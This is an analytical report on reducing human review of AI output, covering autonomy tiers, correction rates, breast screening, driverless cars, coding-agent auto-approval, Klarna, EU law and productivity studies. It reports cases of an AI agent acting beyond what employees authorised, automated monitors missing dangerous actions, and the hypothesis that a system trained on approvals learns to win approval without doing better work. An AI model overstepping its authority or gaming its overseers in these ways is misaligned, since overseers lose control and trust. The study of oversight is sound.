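Some designers want to build the evidence requirements for more autonomy into the software. In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) propose that an AI system earn autonomy one skill at a time. It first only watches people work, then drafts output for full review, then produces output that a person approves before it takes effect, and finally acts alone while software monitors it.

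A system moves up a tier only when a person authorises the move and the record meets these conditions:

1. Reviewers corrected a smaller share of its output in the latest batch than three batches earlier.
2. The share they corrected is below a fixed limit.
3. If the organisation has a tested way to score quality automatically, enough of the output scores above a set level.

The system automatically drops to a lower level of autonomy when the correction rate rises above another limit, or when its inputs look too different from those it has handled before.

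The correction rate is a shaky foundation for these rules, because it depends on the reviewers as much as on the system. It equals p × d + (1 − p) × f, where p is the system's error rate. Suppose clerks check all 10,000 claims, find 70% of the 3% that are wrong, and wrongly reverse 0.5% of the rest. They correct 2.6% of the decisions. That figure could fall to 1.2% in two very different ways:

| | The system improves | The clerks look less carefully |
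|---|---|---|
| System's error rate | 1% | 3% |
| Share of errors that clerks find | 70% | 30% |
| Share of correct decisions that clerks reverse | 0.5% | 0.3% |
| Correction rate | 1.2% | 1.2% |
| Errors that reach customers, per 10,000 claims | 30 | 210 |
| Seeds caught, out of 30 | About 21 | About 9 |

The promotion rule would treat the two columns identically. Weber and Taneja recognise this weakness and recommend monitoring reviewers' engagement with "periodic seeded checks", but they do not say how many or of what kind. In this example, 30 seeds would be enough to tell the columns apart, since the likely ranges for the true hit rate are 52% to 83% in the first column and 17% to 48% in the second.

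The demotion rule has the opposite flaw. If a newspaper story made clerks suspicious and they began to reverse 3% of correct decisions, the correction rate would jump from 2.6% to 5% with no change in the system. A limit of 4% would then demote it automatically. Meanwhile, inattentive clerks would never set off the correction limit, however bad the system became. The insurer could avoid both mistakes by reading the correction rate together with the seeds and the confirmed correct decisions:

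| Corrections | Seeds caught | Correct decisions reversed | Likely cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fall | Same share | Same share | The system has improved |
| Fall | Smaller share | Same or smaller share | Reviewers are looking less carefully |
| Rise | Same share | Same share | The system has got worse, or the claims have changed |
| Rise | Same or larger share | Larger share | Reviewers have become more suspicious |

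The first condition for promotion, that the correction rate has fallen, mostly adds delay. Even if a system's true rate is steady, its latest batch will look better than an earlier one nearly half the time by chance. A system that has needed no corrections for several batches can never meet the condition, because its rate cannot fall below zero. The fixed limit in the second condition is the more useful test.

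Weber and Taneja's pilot compared ways of producing better answers on 40 to 60 prompts per test, with an AI model scoring the results. It did not test any of these rules. Their system stores each human correction as an example to learn from, so an organisation that used seeded errors with it would have to keep them out of that store to prevent the system from learning from mistakes it had not made.

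Their design seems to assume that one professional both corrects the system and authorises its promotion. At the insurer, managers would authorise the promotion and clerks would work with the promoted system. A promotion could meet every condition and still leave the clerks unconvinced, so the insurer would need to measure their acceptance separately.

### Readiness of the organisation

The best-known theory for this purpose is Weiner's. He defines readiness for change as a belief that members of an organisation share, and divides it into change commitment (their joint resolve to carry out the change) and change efficacy (their confidence that together they can). Commitment depends mainly on how much they value the change, and efficacy on whether they think they know what to do and have the time and resources to do it. Clerks could score high on commitment but low on efficacy if they liked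 the idea of leaving routine claims alone but doubted that they could spot the unusual ones that still need them.

In 2014, Shea and colleagues turned the theory into a questionnaire called Organizational Readiness for Implementing Change. Staff rate twelve statements about the people they work with, such as whether they are committed to the change and confident that they can handle its politics. In a laboratory simulation and a small field study, the answers split into two related groups that matched the two parts of Weiner's theory, and staff in the same organisation agreed enough to justify giving it a single score. Shea and colleagues left open whether a high score predicts a successful change. They developed the questionnaire for health care, where the change is usually a new programme and seldom a decision to check less.

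As with any staff survey, people may answer the questionnaire with what their manager wants to read. Kelman's experiment suggests a correction. The insurer could randomly assign half of its clerks to answer on a named form that goes to their manager, and half to answer anonymously through an outside researcher. If the named group reported much more commitment, the difference would be a rough measure of compliance.

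NASA devised technology readiness levels, which now run from 1, for basic principles, to 9, for a system proven in real operations. The Human Readiness Level scale, which the Human Factors and Ergonomics Society published as an American standard in 2021, has nine matching levels for how well a system suits the people who will use it. Its upper levels call for tests with representative users in the real setting. The insurer's system might score 9 for technology readiness because it processes every claim, but it would score lower for human readiness if nobody had tested whether clerks could work as approvers.

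The managers would have had a warning from the gap between the two numbers before they changed the clerks' instructions. But there seems to be little published evidence that projects with higher human readiness levels later have fewer failures, and the ratings depend on experts' judgement. The scale also rates a system's design, not its users' opinions. A claims system could reach level 9 even if its clerks used it competently but would still check every windscreen claim when nobody was counting their checks.

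## Organisations that reduced human review, and the conditions they set

An organisation that cuts back human review has to decide what evidence is enough, who can approve the change, what people will still check, and what would make it restore the earlier level of review. Breast-screening programmes, driverless car companies, makers of coding tools and the payments company Klarna have answered these questions very differently, and only breast screening had a randomised trial.

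### Breast screening with one radiologist or two

Lund University's MASAI trial tested whether software could be used to decide which mammograms in Swedish screening need the usual two radiologists. The software marked suspicious areas and gave each image a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read images scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. Researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this method or to ordinary double reading (HealthDay, 2026).

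The trial measured the radiologists and the software together, whereas the insurer's audit measured only its system. The trial's main measure was the number of interval cancers, which doctors find after a normal screening result and before the next appointment. The researchers wanted to show that the new method was not worse than double reading by more than a margin fixed in advance. The new method met that standard, with 82 interval cancers against 93 for double reading, or 1.55 per 1,000 women against 1.76.

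Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* presents this as 12% fewer interval cancers. With so few cases, the true rate could be anywhere from about 35% lower to 19% higher. The trial is therefore good evidence that the change did not cause many more missed cancers, but weak evidence that it prevented any. The evidence on detection is stronger. Radiologists found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper whose expert panel supports AI-assisted reading. Counting interval cancers in the total, screening caught about 80% of cancers with the software and about 74% without it. Both methods raised false alarms for 1.5% of healthy women.

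The researchers set the rule for the trial, and Sweden's regional health authorities now decide whether to adopt it. At least one radiologist still looked at every image, and radiologists still decided whom to recall. Readings fell by 44%, from two per woman to about 1.1, so about one woman in eight had a second reader.

During the trial, a planned safety analysis of the first 80,033 women could have given the researchers a reason to return to two readers. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, reports that radiologists found 6.1 cancers per 1,000 women with the software and 5.1 without it. A region that has adopted the method no longer has a comparison group and must wait about two years to count interval cancers.

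A software update can also change which scans the rule sends to two readers. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* compared an older and a newer version of a screening model. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, and the older one to 87.1%. Under the MASAI rule, more of those cancers would go to two readers, but the number of healthy women whose scans get a second reader could also change. A region would be wise to test an update as if it were a new system.

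Kristina Lång, who led the trial, says that many Swedish regions have begun using the method and that starting is easy because it mostly means adding software to existing IT systems. That addresses technical readiness, but radiologists may still be uneasy about reading alone. They may also dismiss correct marks, as the second readers in Sossavi's experiment did, but MASAI's results already include any such mistakes because the researchers counted the cancers that the whole process missed.

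### Driverless cars without safety drivers

In a self-driving test car, the reviewer is the safety driver, who sits at the wheel and takes over when the software makes a mistake. Companies have removed safety drivers without having to reach any single score. Under California's 2018 rules for driverless testing, a company had to certify that its car could drive with nobody inside and that the company had tested it in controlled conditions like those it would meet on the road.

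Waymo, which opened driverless rides to the public near Phoenix, Arizona, in October 2020, published more evidence than that. Its cars had driven 6.1 million miles in the area with safety drivers and 65,000 without. Waymo reported 47 collisions and minor contacts, including 29 that simulations predicted would have happened if a safety driver had not taken over. Counting the simulated contacts avoids the masking that Azevedo describes, in which reviewers' corrections make a system look better than it is.

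Waymo had not driven enough miles to show whether its cars would kill fewer people than human drivers do. The US has a little over one road death per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, a company would need to drive about 250 million miles without a death to show that its cars were no worse, roughly 40 times what Waymo had driven.

In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles decided whether cars could run without a driver, and another state body decided whether companies could charge for rides. Remote staff remained available to help cars that got stuck. The department could suspend permits, and in October 2023 it suspended those of Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, after a crash in San Francisco. A human driver had hit a pedestrian and thrown her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet as it tried to pull over.

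One accident is weak evidence of an error rate, but the California Department of Motor Vehicles also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information. It let Cruise keep testing with safety drivers, the stage before driverless operation. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, while Waymo opened driverless services in other cities.

### Coding tools with an automated reviewer

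Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* explains that Claude Code used to ask for approval before every file change and command. Auto mode hands most of these approvals to an AI model, which blocks actions that look destructive, irreversible or aimed at something outside the user's environment.

Anthropic justifies the change by comparing the automated reviewer with the people it replaced. It paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code in a test environment, and partway through each session it replaced one approval request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests.

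Auto mode blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and testers refused only 6 that auto mode allowed. If both had checked every command, they would have stopped 943, compared with 937 for auto mode alone. Adding a person to every approval would have raised d in the checking rule from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers may have been less careful than programmers at work, because the code was not theirs and they had nothing to lose if the command ran. An earlier version of auto mode also did worse on real cases. In March, Anthropic tested it on 52 actions in which Claude had gone beyond what employees authorised, and it let 17% through. With so few cases, the true share could be between about 9% and 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the automated reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it.

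Anthropic made auto mode the default on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Large business customers had to opt in at first, and their administrators can switch it off. For some actions, such as sending a company's secrets to an outside site, a user has to run them personally or leave auto mode. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

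In auto mode, Claude Code goes back to asking for approval after the automated reviewer blocks three actions in a row or twenty in a session. This protects individual sessions, but Anthropic has not named a miss rate at which it would stop making auto mode the default. In October, it announced that auto mode would also become the default in most of its other apps.

Cursor, a rival coding tool, has also reduced human review. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, explain that people who see too many approval requests stop reading them. Cursor's automated reviewer checks only actions that existing rules do not already allow or confine. It blocks about 4% of those and gives the agent its reasons, so the agent can often find a safer route. About 7% of chats lead to an interruption, whereas some business customers previously had roughly 40% of actions blocked.

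Cursor tested its reviewer on 6,122 labelled cases from its own developers' work and on invented dangerous cases, but Gomes and McPeak do not report what share of the dangerous actions it caught. Their figures show that users are interrupted less often, but not whether they are safer. Auto-review is now the default for new users, and existing users can turn it on.

### Klarna's partial return to human service

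Klarna's AI assistant answers customers without an employee approving each reply. In February 2024 the company reported that the assistant was handling two-thirds of its customer service chats. Conversations took two minutes instead of eleven, and repeat enquiries had fallen by 25%, according to Fortune (2024). TechRadar's *Europe's largest fintech firm froze recruitment* adds Klarna's claim that customers were as satisfied with the assistant as with human agents, but notes that some of the fall in repeat enquiries may have come from people who did not want to deal with a chatbot.

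Klarna's management could make this decision alone, and human agents kept the remaining third of the chats. The company does not seem to have said in advance what result would lead it to reconsider. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, said that Klarna had given cost too much weight, which lowered quality (Fortune, 2025). His new condition was that a customer can always reach a person, according to PYMNTS's *Klarna Focuses on Human-Powered Customer Service*. Klarna began testing remote staff, who he hoped would eventually replace its few thousand outsourced agents.

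Outsource Accelerator, a trade site, reported in May 2025 that the assistant still handled about two-thirds of enquiries, with responses 82% faster and 25% fewer repeat issues. These may be the 2024 figures again, since a fall from eleven minutes to two is also 82%. By early 2026 Siemiatkowski expected the workforce to shrink from about 3,000 to under 2,000 by 2030, according to Entrepreneur's *This Fintech Giant Plans to Cut One-Third of Roles By 2030*.

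Klarna's assistant did well on every measure the company had published, but the chief executive still thought the service was inadequate. This fits the explanation that a metric can leave out something that matters, although here a manager noticed the problem, rather than a reviewer.

### What selected success stories cannot prove

Companies choose which stories to publish and have little reason to publish the bad ones. Klarna's launch figures made a good success story for over a year. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes customers who are happy with auto mode, and is unlikely to include any who tried it and switched it off. Anthropic could have found enough success stories for the page even if only five in a hundred customers had benefited.

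A refusal rate doesn't show how often an automated reviewer stops dangerous actions. A team at Gusto, a payroll software company, found that auto mode had refused at least one action in about 10% of sessions. The customer story presents this as evidence that the automated reviewer is useful, but wrongly blocked harmless actions could account for the whole figure. In Anthropic's March tests, auto mode wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions. If it checks 25 harmless actions in a session, the chance that it wrongly blocks at least one is 1 − 0.996^25, or about 10%.

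A success story is evidence that an organisation managed to reduce review, but not of how often others fail or what would have happened without the change. The MASAI trial could estimate what would have happened without the change because half the women had ordinary double reading. Famous failures are also a selected group, since Cruise and Klarna drew attention that a small firm quietly rehiring its clerks would not.

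### Who takes the blame for a missed error

According to the organisational explanation of a trust gap, reviewers keep checking because they fear being blamed for errors, and a high audit score does little to change that.

Safety drivers have had good reason for such fears. In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Prosecutors found no basis for criminal charges against Uber but charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television programme on her phone. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. Some of the blame was fair, but her job was to stay alert for hours in a car that rarely needed her. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) uses the term "moral crumple zone" for people who are better placed to absorb blame than to prevent harm.

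David Woods, who studies how people work with complex machines, has described a related problem, the responsibility-authority double bind, in which people answer for the result of their work but have no authority over how to do it. In his example, managers at a nuclear plant told staff to follow written procedures to the letter, although the procedures were incomplete and sometimes contradictory. Staff were in the wrong if they departed from a procedure, and also if they followed one that turned out to be inadequate. Getting a procedure changed was slow. Staff coped by secretly working around the rules, which one worker described as "doing what the boss wanted, not what he said".

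Woods finds the same trap in software that advises people. A person is at fault if she rejects advice that proves right, follows advice that proves wrong, or rightly doubts the advice but then handles the problem badly herself. Calling the output "only advice" does not help her, because she still answers for the result.

The insurer's clerks are in this position if their managers tell them to leave routine claims alone but hold an inquiry whenever one goes wrong. A clerk who notices a bad decision must either disobey by reopening it or take the blame for the error. Privately looking the claim up in another program would be similar to the nuclear workers' use of secret methods.

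| Case | Who mainly answers for an error that nobody caught | What happened to human checking |
|---|---|---|
| Breast screening | The programme for using one reader, and the radiologist for her own reading | It fell where the rule allowed one reader |
| Driverless cars | The company, which can lose its permit | The safety driver left the car |
| Coding tools | Usually the programmer | Programmers were already approving almost everything |
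| Klarna | The company | Customers got answers that no employee had checked |

In breast screening and driverless cars, the organisation that removed a human check also took responsibility for its absence. Programmers don't fit the simple form of the organisational explanation, because they still answer for what their agents do yet approve 97% of the agents' requests. Fear of blame probably matters most when an error is easy to trace to one person and hard to undo, such as a wrongly refused claim, and less when requests arrive by the dozen and most mistakes are easy to reverse. Nobody measured how much blame the reviewers in these cases expected, so the cases cannot test the explanation directly.

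Passi and Singh, who observed scientists testing coding agents in a biology laboratory, recommend that organisations make people responsible for oversight only if they also give them the time, training, authority and expertise to do it. They point out that a pause button is useless to someone who cannot tell what the agent has done. For the insurer, the same principle means that the manager who told clerks not to review a type of claim should answer for errors in those claims.

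### What EU law requires of overseers

The law requires some reviewers to be ready to overrule even an accurate system. Under Article 14 of the EU's AI Act, companies that supply high-risk systems must enable overseers to understand what the system can and cannot do, notice when it malfunctions, interpret its output, and stay aware of the temptation to rely on it automatically. Overseers must also be able to override or stop the system.

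Article 14 requires oversight measures to suit the system's risks, autonomy and context, but it does not set a share of outputs that people must check or a number they must override. An organisation could therefore check a high-risk system's output less often and still comply, provided that its overseers were able to step in. Disabling the button that lets them reopen a case would be much harder to justify.

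The strictest rule applies to systems that identify people remotely, for example from camera images of their faces. Nobody may act on a match until at least two competent people have confirmed it separately. National or EU lawmakers can waive this for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) delayed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the listed high-risk uses, partly because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The duties apply to AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. That date should cover much medical software, including programs that read mammograms. Systems already on the market by the relevant date will fall under the rules only if their design changes significantly afterwards, but suppliers and users of systems intended for public authorities must comply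 by 2 August 2030. The insurer's claims system would probably not count as high-risk, because the Act's list covers risk assessment and pricing in life and health insurance, not claims for windscreens or luggage.

Critics doubt that these duties will produce real scrutiny. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the Act's focus on suppliers neglects how design and working conditions cause over-reliance, and that a duty to make people aware of a bias is difficult to enforce. Article 26 partly fills the gap by requiring organisations that use a system to give oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. But Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, warns that officials can formally have the power to override a system but rarely use it when they are short of time and judged on output. He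 wants public bodies to test whether staff can still spot failures after long exposure to a system.

### The argument that agents push people out of oversight

An organisation that plans to restore human review if something goes wrong assumes its people will still be able to do it. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, think this assumption is unsafe because overseeing AI wears away the abilities it requires. People who mostly approve a system's work stop practising the work themselves and lose track of what the system is doing, so they are badly prepared for a rare failure. The idea goes back to Bainbridge's *Ironies of Automation* (1983), which discussed operators of industrial processes.

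Mitchell and colleagues add a danger specific to AI that learns from its users. A tired overseer might approve a plan because it reads well, and the developer might then count the approval as a success and train the next version on it. Over time, the system could get better at winning approval without getting better at the work. They do not claim to have observed this in a deployed system.

Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that users will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent asks for permission in the middle of a plan that keeps moving. They add that agents are improving too fast for people to catch up. Their evidence of lasting harm to overseers is thin. It includes programmers' accounts of their own boredom and a brain-activity study of people writing essays with AI, which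 may have little bearing on experienced staff who supervise agents for months.

Mitchell and colleagues agree that better explanations and activity logs help, but disagree with people who expect these to solve the problem, because a worn-out reviewer may not read them closely and no screen design can fix overlong sessions or a reviewer's lack of skill for the task. They also dispute the claim that better-behaved AI will make oversight unnecessary. They argue that nobody has yet demonstrated AI that reliable, and that training a system on people's approval will not produce it if those people have stopped paying attention.

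Anthropic's experiment supports part of Mitchell and colleagues' argument, since testers refused fewer dangerous commands the longer they worked. But if constant requests wear reviewers down, removing most of those requests may lose little real oversight and leave people more attentive to the decisions that remain. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval and only 3% of its requests to take a single action. Mitchell and colleagues also recommend automated checks and limits on which actions need approval, but in addition to human review rather than in place of it.

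The greater danger may be that people lose skills they use less once review is reduced. Radiologists in the MASAI trial read 44% fewer images, and the trial was not designed to show whether reading fewer would make them less accurate after ten years. Klarna stopped most hiring and let its workforce shrink, so when its chief executive wanted more human customer service, the company had to try a new way of staffing it.

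Mitchell and colleagues suggest that overseers should regularly do the underlying task without AI. The insurer could ask each clerk to decide 20 claims a month before seeing the system's answer. With 50 clerks, that would produce 1,000 independent decisions a month, which the insurer could also use to measure how its clerks rely on the system.

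## Whether less checking produces measurable gains

If the insurer's clerks stopped reopening routine claims, the managers could report a large saving in hours within a month. They could report it even if the insurer was losing money, because time sheets don't record the errors that the skipped checks would have caught.

### Hours and errors at the insurer

Suppose a clerk takes 20 minutes to decide a claim by hand and 12 minutes to re-check one the system has decided. Deciding all 10,000 monthly claims by hand takes 3,333 hours. Re-checking every decision takes 2,000 hours, and re-checking 15% takes 300. The system therefore saves 40% of the hours even if clerks check everything, and 91% if they check 15%.

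At €30 an hour, a 12-minute check costs the €6 used in the checking rule. Cutting checks to 15% frees 1,700 hours a month, worth €51,000, and leaves 8,500 claims unchecked. If 3% of those are wrong, clerks who find 70% of errors would have caught about 178 of these errors. At €400 each, they cost about €71,000, so the insurer loses about €20,000 a month compared with full checking. If 2% are wrong, the clerks would have caught 119 errors worth about €48,000, so the insurer gains about €3,000 a month.

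The audit's range for the error rate, about 2% to 4%, covers both results, and the saving in hours is the same in each.

Which claims a team checks matters as much as how many it checks. In the earlier comparison, 3% of claims are wrong and the 3,000 riskier ones contain most of the errors. The table adds two ways of checking 15% of the claims.

| Policy | Hours | Cost of clerks' time | Loss from errors that get through | Total |
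|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check everything | 2,000 | €60,000 | €36,000 | €96,000 |
| Check a random 15% | 300 | €9,000 | €107,400 | €116,400 |
| Check 15%, all from the riskier claims | 300 | €9,000 | €87,800 | €96,800 |
| Check all 3,000 riskier claims | 600 | €18,000 | €55,600 | €73,600 |

A manager who compared only hours would choose one of the 300-hour policies, although the 600-hour policy costs at least €23,000 less per month. The table leaves out the option of deciding every claim by hand because the insurer never measured how many mistakes its clerks make on their own.

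If checking clerks wrongly reverse 0.5% of correct decisions, skipping 8,500 checks also avoids about 41 of these errors, and the €20,000 loss falls to about €4,000. But the insurer saves the €51,000 only if it uses the freed hours, for example by cutting overtime or handling more claims. Otherwise, it loses money at either error rate.

### Measuring time saved together with errors

Lijo proposes a way to report hours and errors together. An organisation compares the work done with and without the tool, from the start of each task until someone uses the result. It records the time each way of working takes, and an auditor who doesn't know which is which counts the finished pieces that contain a fault. If the tool saves time but lets through more faults, one division shows whether it is worth using:

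break-even cost of an error = time saved per task / extra errors per task

A tool that saves 18 minutes per task but lets through three extra errors per 100 tasks saves time overall only if correcting an error takes less than 600 minutes on average (18 / 0.03).

Cutting checks to a random 15% of claims saves the insurer an average of 10.2 minutes a claim and, at a 3% error rate, lets through about 1.8 extra errors per 100 claims. The cut breaks even if a missed error costs €286, which is equivalent to about 570 minutes of a clerk's time. The insurer estimates that a missed error costs €400, so the cut loses money. At a 2% error rate, the break-even cost rises to €429 and the cut saves money. Managers who doubt the €400 estimate need to decide only whether a typical error costs more or less than €286 if the error rate is 3%.

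The same division can show that a time saving isn't worthwhile. Lijo applies it to an experiment in which Dell'Acqua and colleagues gave consultants a task chosen because GPT-4 handled it badly. Consultants without AI took 37.7 minutes and were right 84.5% of the time. Those who had GPT-4 and a short introduction to prompting took 26.2 minutes and were right 60% of the time. They finished 30% faster, but the tool was worthwhile only if catching and undoing a wrong answer took less than about 47 minutes, which is not much longer than the whole task took without AI.

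Counting errors takes far more work than counting hours, which may be one reason organisations mostly report hours. Suppose the insurer cut checks to 15% in half of its offices and audited 1,000 finished claims from each half. If the system is wrong 3% of the time, the estimate of extra errors would range from roughly 0.6 to 2.9 per 100 claims. The cut saves money if it adds fewer than about 1.3, so the audit would not show whether it saves or loses money. With 8,000 claims from each half, the range would narrow to about 1.4 to 2.2 and show that the cut loses money. At 20 minutes a claim, those audits would take over 5,000 hours.

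### The limit that full review puts on speed

Checking every decision limits how much a better system can speed up the work. The insurer's clerks need 12 minutes to check a decision and 20 to decide a claim by hand, so if they check everything, they can work at most 1.67 times as fast as by hand, even with an instant and flawless system.

Lijo calculates the same kind of limit for GDPval, OpenAI's test of AI on professional tasks. Experts took an average of 404 minutes to do a task and 109 to review a finished one, so a process in which an expert reviews every output can be at most 3.7 times as fast as the expert alone. For GPT-5, a 2025 model, Lijo estimates that the process is between 1.1 and 3.6 times as fast, depending on how much work a rejected draft needs. OpenAI's announcement described the leading models as roughly 100 times faster than experts, but that figure counts only the time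 the model takes.

Checking less is therefore the obvious way to save a lot with a system that is already accurate, but the insurer could also make each check quicker. If attaching the policy clause and the main evidence to each decision cut a check from 12 minutes to 6, and clerks still found 70% of the errors, checking everything would cost €30,000 in time and €66,000 in total, which is less than any policy in the table.

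### Reviewers that were told the wrong error rate

Lijo also ran an experiment on how information about a system affects a reviewer's checking. The reviewers were AI models, so the experiment is direct evidence about automated review but only suggestive about the insurer's clerks.

Claude Haiku 5.5 drafted short briefs, each with nine financial figures from three companies' quarterly reports, and one error was then planted in some of the drafts. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reviewed them with a tool that looked up one line of a company's accounts at a time. Its instructions counted each lookup as 3 minutes and each missed error as 10 hours. Checking all nine figures therefore takes 27 minutes, which saves time on average when more than 4.5% of drafts contain an error.

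In the main comparison, 30% of the 40 drafts contained an error. When the instructions gave the true rate, the model looked up figures in every review and no error got through. When they gave a false rate of 3%, the model looked up nothing in 29 of the 40 reviews, and a wrong figure got through in nine briefs (22.5%). By the time values in the instructions, the false rate saved 21 minutes of checking per draft but lost 135 minutes to missed errors.

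The model was no worse at recognising errors when it was given the false 3% error rate for the drafter. Whenever it looked up a line that exposed a planted error, it corrected the figure. Skipping the checks would have been the right decision if the rate had really been 3%, so the fault lay in the number it received. Warning the model to treat the drafter's track record as unverified helped little. In 26 of 40 reviews with that warning, it called the 3% figure unverified and then checked nothing.

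An insurer could repeat this mistake by setting up an AI reviewer based on the 1% error rate for routine claims and then sending it riskier claims, where the rate is 7.7%. It could also make the mistake by using an error rate from an audit of claims that clerks had already corrected.

The experiment also produced a case in which less checking would have been worthwhile. Apart from the planted errors, Haiku's 140 briefs contained no mistakes. The rule of three puts its error rate below about 2.1%, under the 4.5% at which checking becomes worthwhile. In a separate test, Sonnet received 20 unaltered drafts with no information about the drafter's accuracy, checked every line and corrected nothing. Drafting and review cost 2.2 times as much as having Sonnet write the briefs alone, and took 3.2 times as long.

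Lijo tested a single reviewing model whose instructions spelled out the costs. It nearly always checked either everything or nothing, though a clerk could check half the file. Lijo also cites studies in which AI reviewers kept relying on misleading information despite warnings, so it is less likely that the warning failed because of a quirk of this test.

### Programmers timed with and without AI

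*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) is the best-known randomised trial of AI's effect on working time, though the models it used are long out of date. METR recruited 16 programmers, who completed 246 tasks averaging two hours each on projects they had worked on for about five years. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on each task.

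The programmers expected AI to cut their working time by 24%, but it increased their working time by 19%, with a 95% interval of 2% to 39%. Afterwards, they still believed AI had made them 20% faster. A company that measured time saved by asking them would have recorded a large gain, even though the tool was slowing them down.

Checking accounts for part of the slowdown. In screen recordings of 74 tasks, programmers who could use AI spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up its output, and they accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. If the tasks took 119% of the normal time, removing all of that review would still leave them at about 108%. Becker and colleagues found evidence for five causes of the slowdown: low AI reliability, over-optimism about AI, the programmers' deep knowledge of their own code, the size and complexity of the projects, and unwritten knowledge that the AI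 lacked. The projects also had strict standards, as did those in METR's later study of whether maintainers would merge AI code.

The widely cited 19% slowdown is uncertain. Lijo re-analysed the published data and found a slowdown of 19% for a typical task but 24% in total hours. With a method better suited to a sample of only 16 people, the interval for the 19% estimate just includes zero. Because nobody did the same task both with and without AI, Lijo calculates that the share of tasks on which AI helped could be anywhere from 3% to 82%.

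METR repeated the experiment from August 2025 with newer tools, 10 of the original programmers and 47 new ones. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that tasks took 18% less time with AI for the returning programmers and 4% less for the new ones. Both intervals include zero, ranging from 38% less time to 9% more for the returning programmers and from 15% less to 9% more for the new ones.

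The trial had a more basic problem, because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they did not want to do by hand. One participant finished none of the tasks that the coin flip assigned to manual work. A cut in pay from $150 an hour to $50 probably made people more selective too. The missing people and tasks were likely those for which AI helped most, so METR thinks the true speed-up was larger, but it calls its data very weak evidence of how much larger. Programmers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken.

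The insurer faces the same deadline. A year from now, few clerks may be willing or able to decide hundreds of claims by hand for a comparison, so the insurer should measure its manual error rate and working time while its staff still decide some claims by hand.

METR has since run a pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), in which all participants had eight hours to do the same task, making a program for training AI models run faster. METR randomly gave each of them either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. The pilot shows that a better model can save skilled people a lot of time, but it does not measure the gain from using AI over working without it, because every participant had AI.

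### Speed, value and rework

People who work faster may spend the time they save on less important work. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April and asked separately about speed and value. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI, but estimates of the extra value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the wording of the question. METR suspects that people use AI for tasks that it speeds up, even when those tasks matter less. For example, a researcher might take an hour to build an interactive dashboard that would once have taken a week, even if the project has little need for it.

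Even the value estimates may be too high. METR's own staff, who know how badly programmers misjudged their speed in the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. The survey did not use a random sample, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed took part.

Rework also uses up some of the time saved. Workday (2026), which sells personnel and finance software, announced that workers lose nearly 40% of the time AI saves them to correcting, rewriting and verifying its output. The full report, *Beyond Productivity*, gives 37%, based on a survey of 3,200 people at companies with revenue of at least $100 million. Workday has an interest in the result, because the announcement contrasts its own tools with those of other companies, whose users must fact-check the answers.

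The calculation is also less reliable than the headline suggests. Respondents chose ranges for the hours they saved and lost, and Workday used the midpoints. METR's programmers could not tell whether AI had saved them any time, so the ranges may be far off. The 37% is also a ratio between two different kinds of work, because the survey asked people how much time they saved through their own use of AI but how much they spent fixing poor AI output from others.

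If people spend hours repairing AI output that a colleague passed on, the colleague probably checked too little, so telling everyone to check less could increase the rework. The survey also found that 77% of daily users review AI work at least as carefully as human work, which is sensible unless the AI makes far fewer errors than people do.

*Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes data from Faros AI on 22,000 developers in 4,000 teams. By May 2026, individual developers were still producing more with AI, but review time, bugs per developer and incidents per pull request had grown several times faster than their output. Developers could still save time overall. If AI cuts 20 hours of other work by 10%, it saves two hours, and doubling a one-hour review adds back only one. Bugs rose along with review time, so much of the extra review was probably necessary.

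Work can also pile up outside human review. According to O'Reilly, a technology publisher, CircleCI analysed 28 million runs of the automated steps that build and test software. Runs rose by 59%, but for the median team the flow of changes into the main version of the code fell by 7%. The share of successful builds dropped to 70.8%, the lowest in five years. Such a team would gain little by skipping human review, because much of its code fails before reaching it.

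### Output across whole companies

The largest 2026 survey of these effects among companies found very small gains so far. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed executives at nearly 6,000 firms in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia between November 2025 and January 2026. Although 69% of the firms used AI, 89% of the executives reported no effect on sales per employee over the previous three years. The average reported gain was 0.29%, and the executives expected a gain of 1.4% over the next three years.

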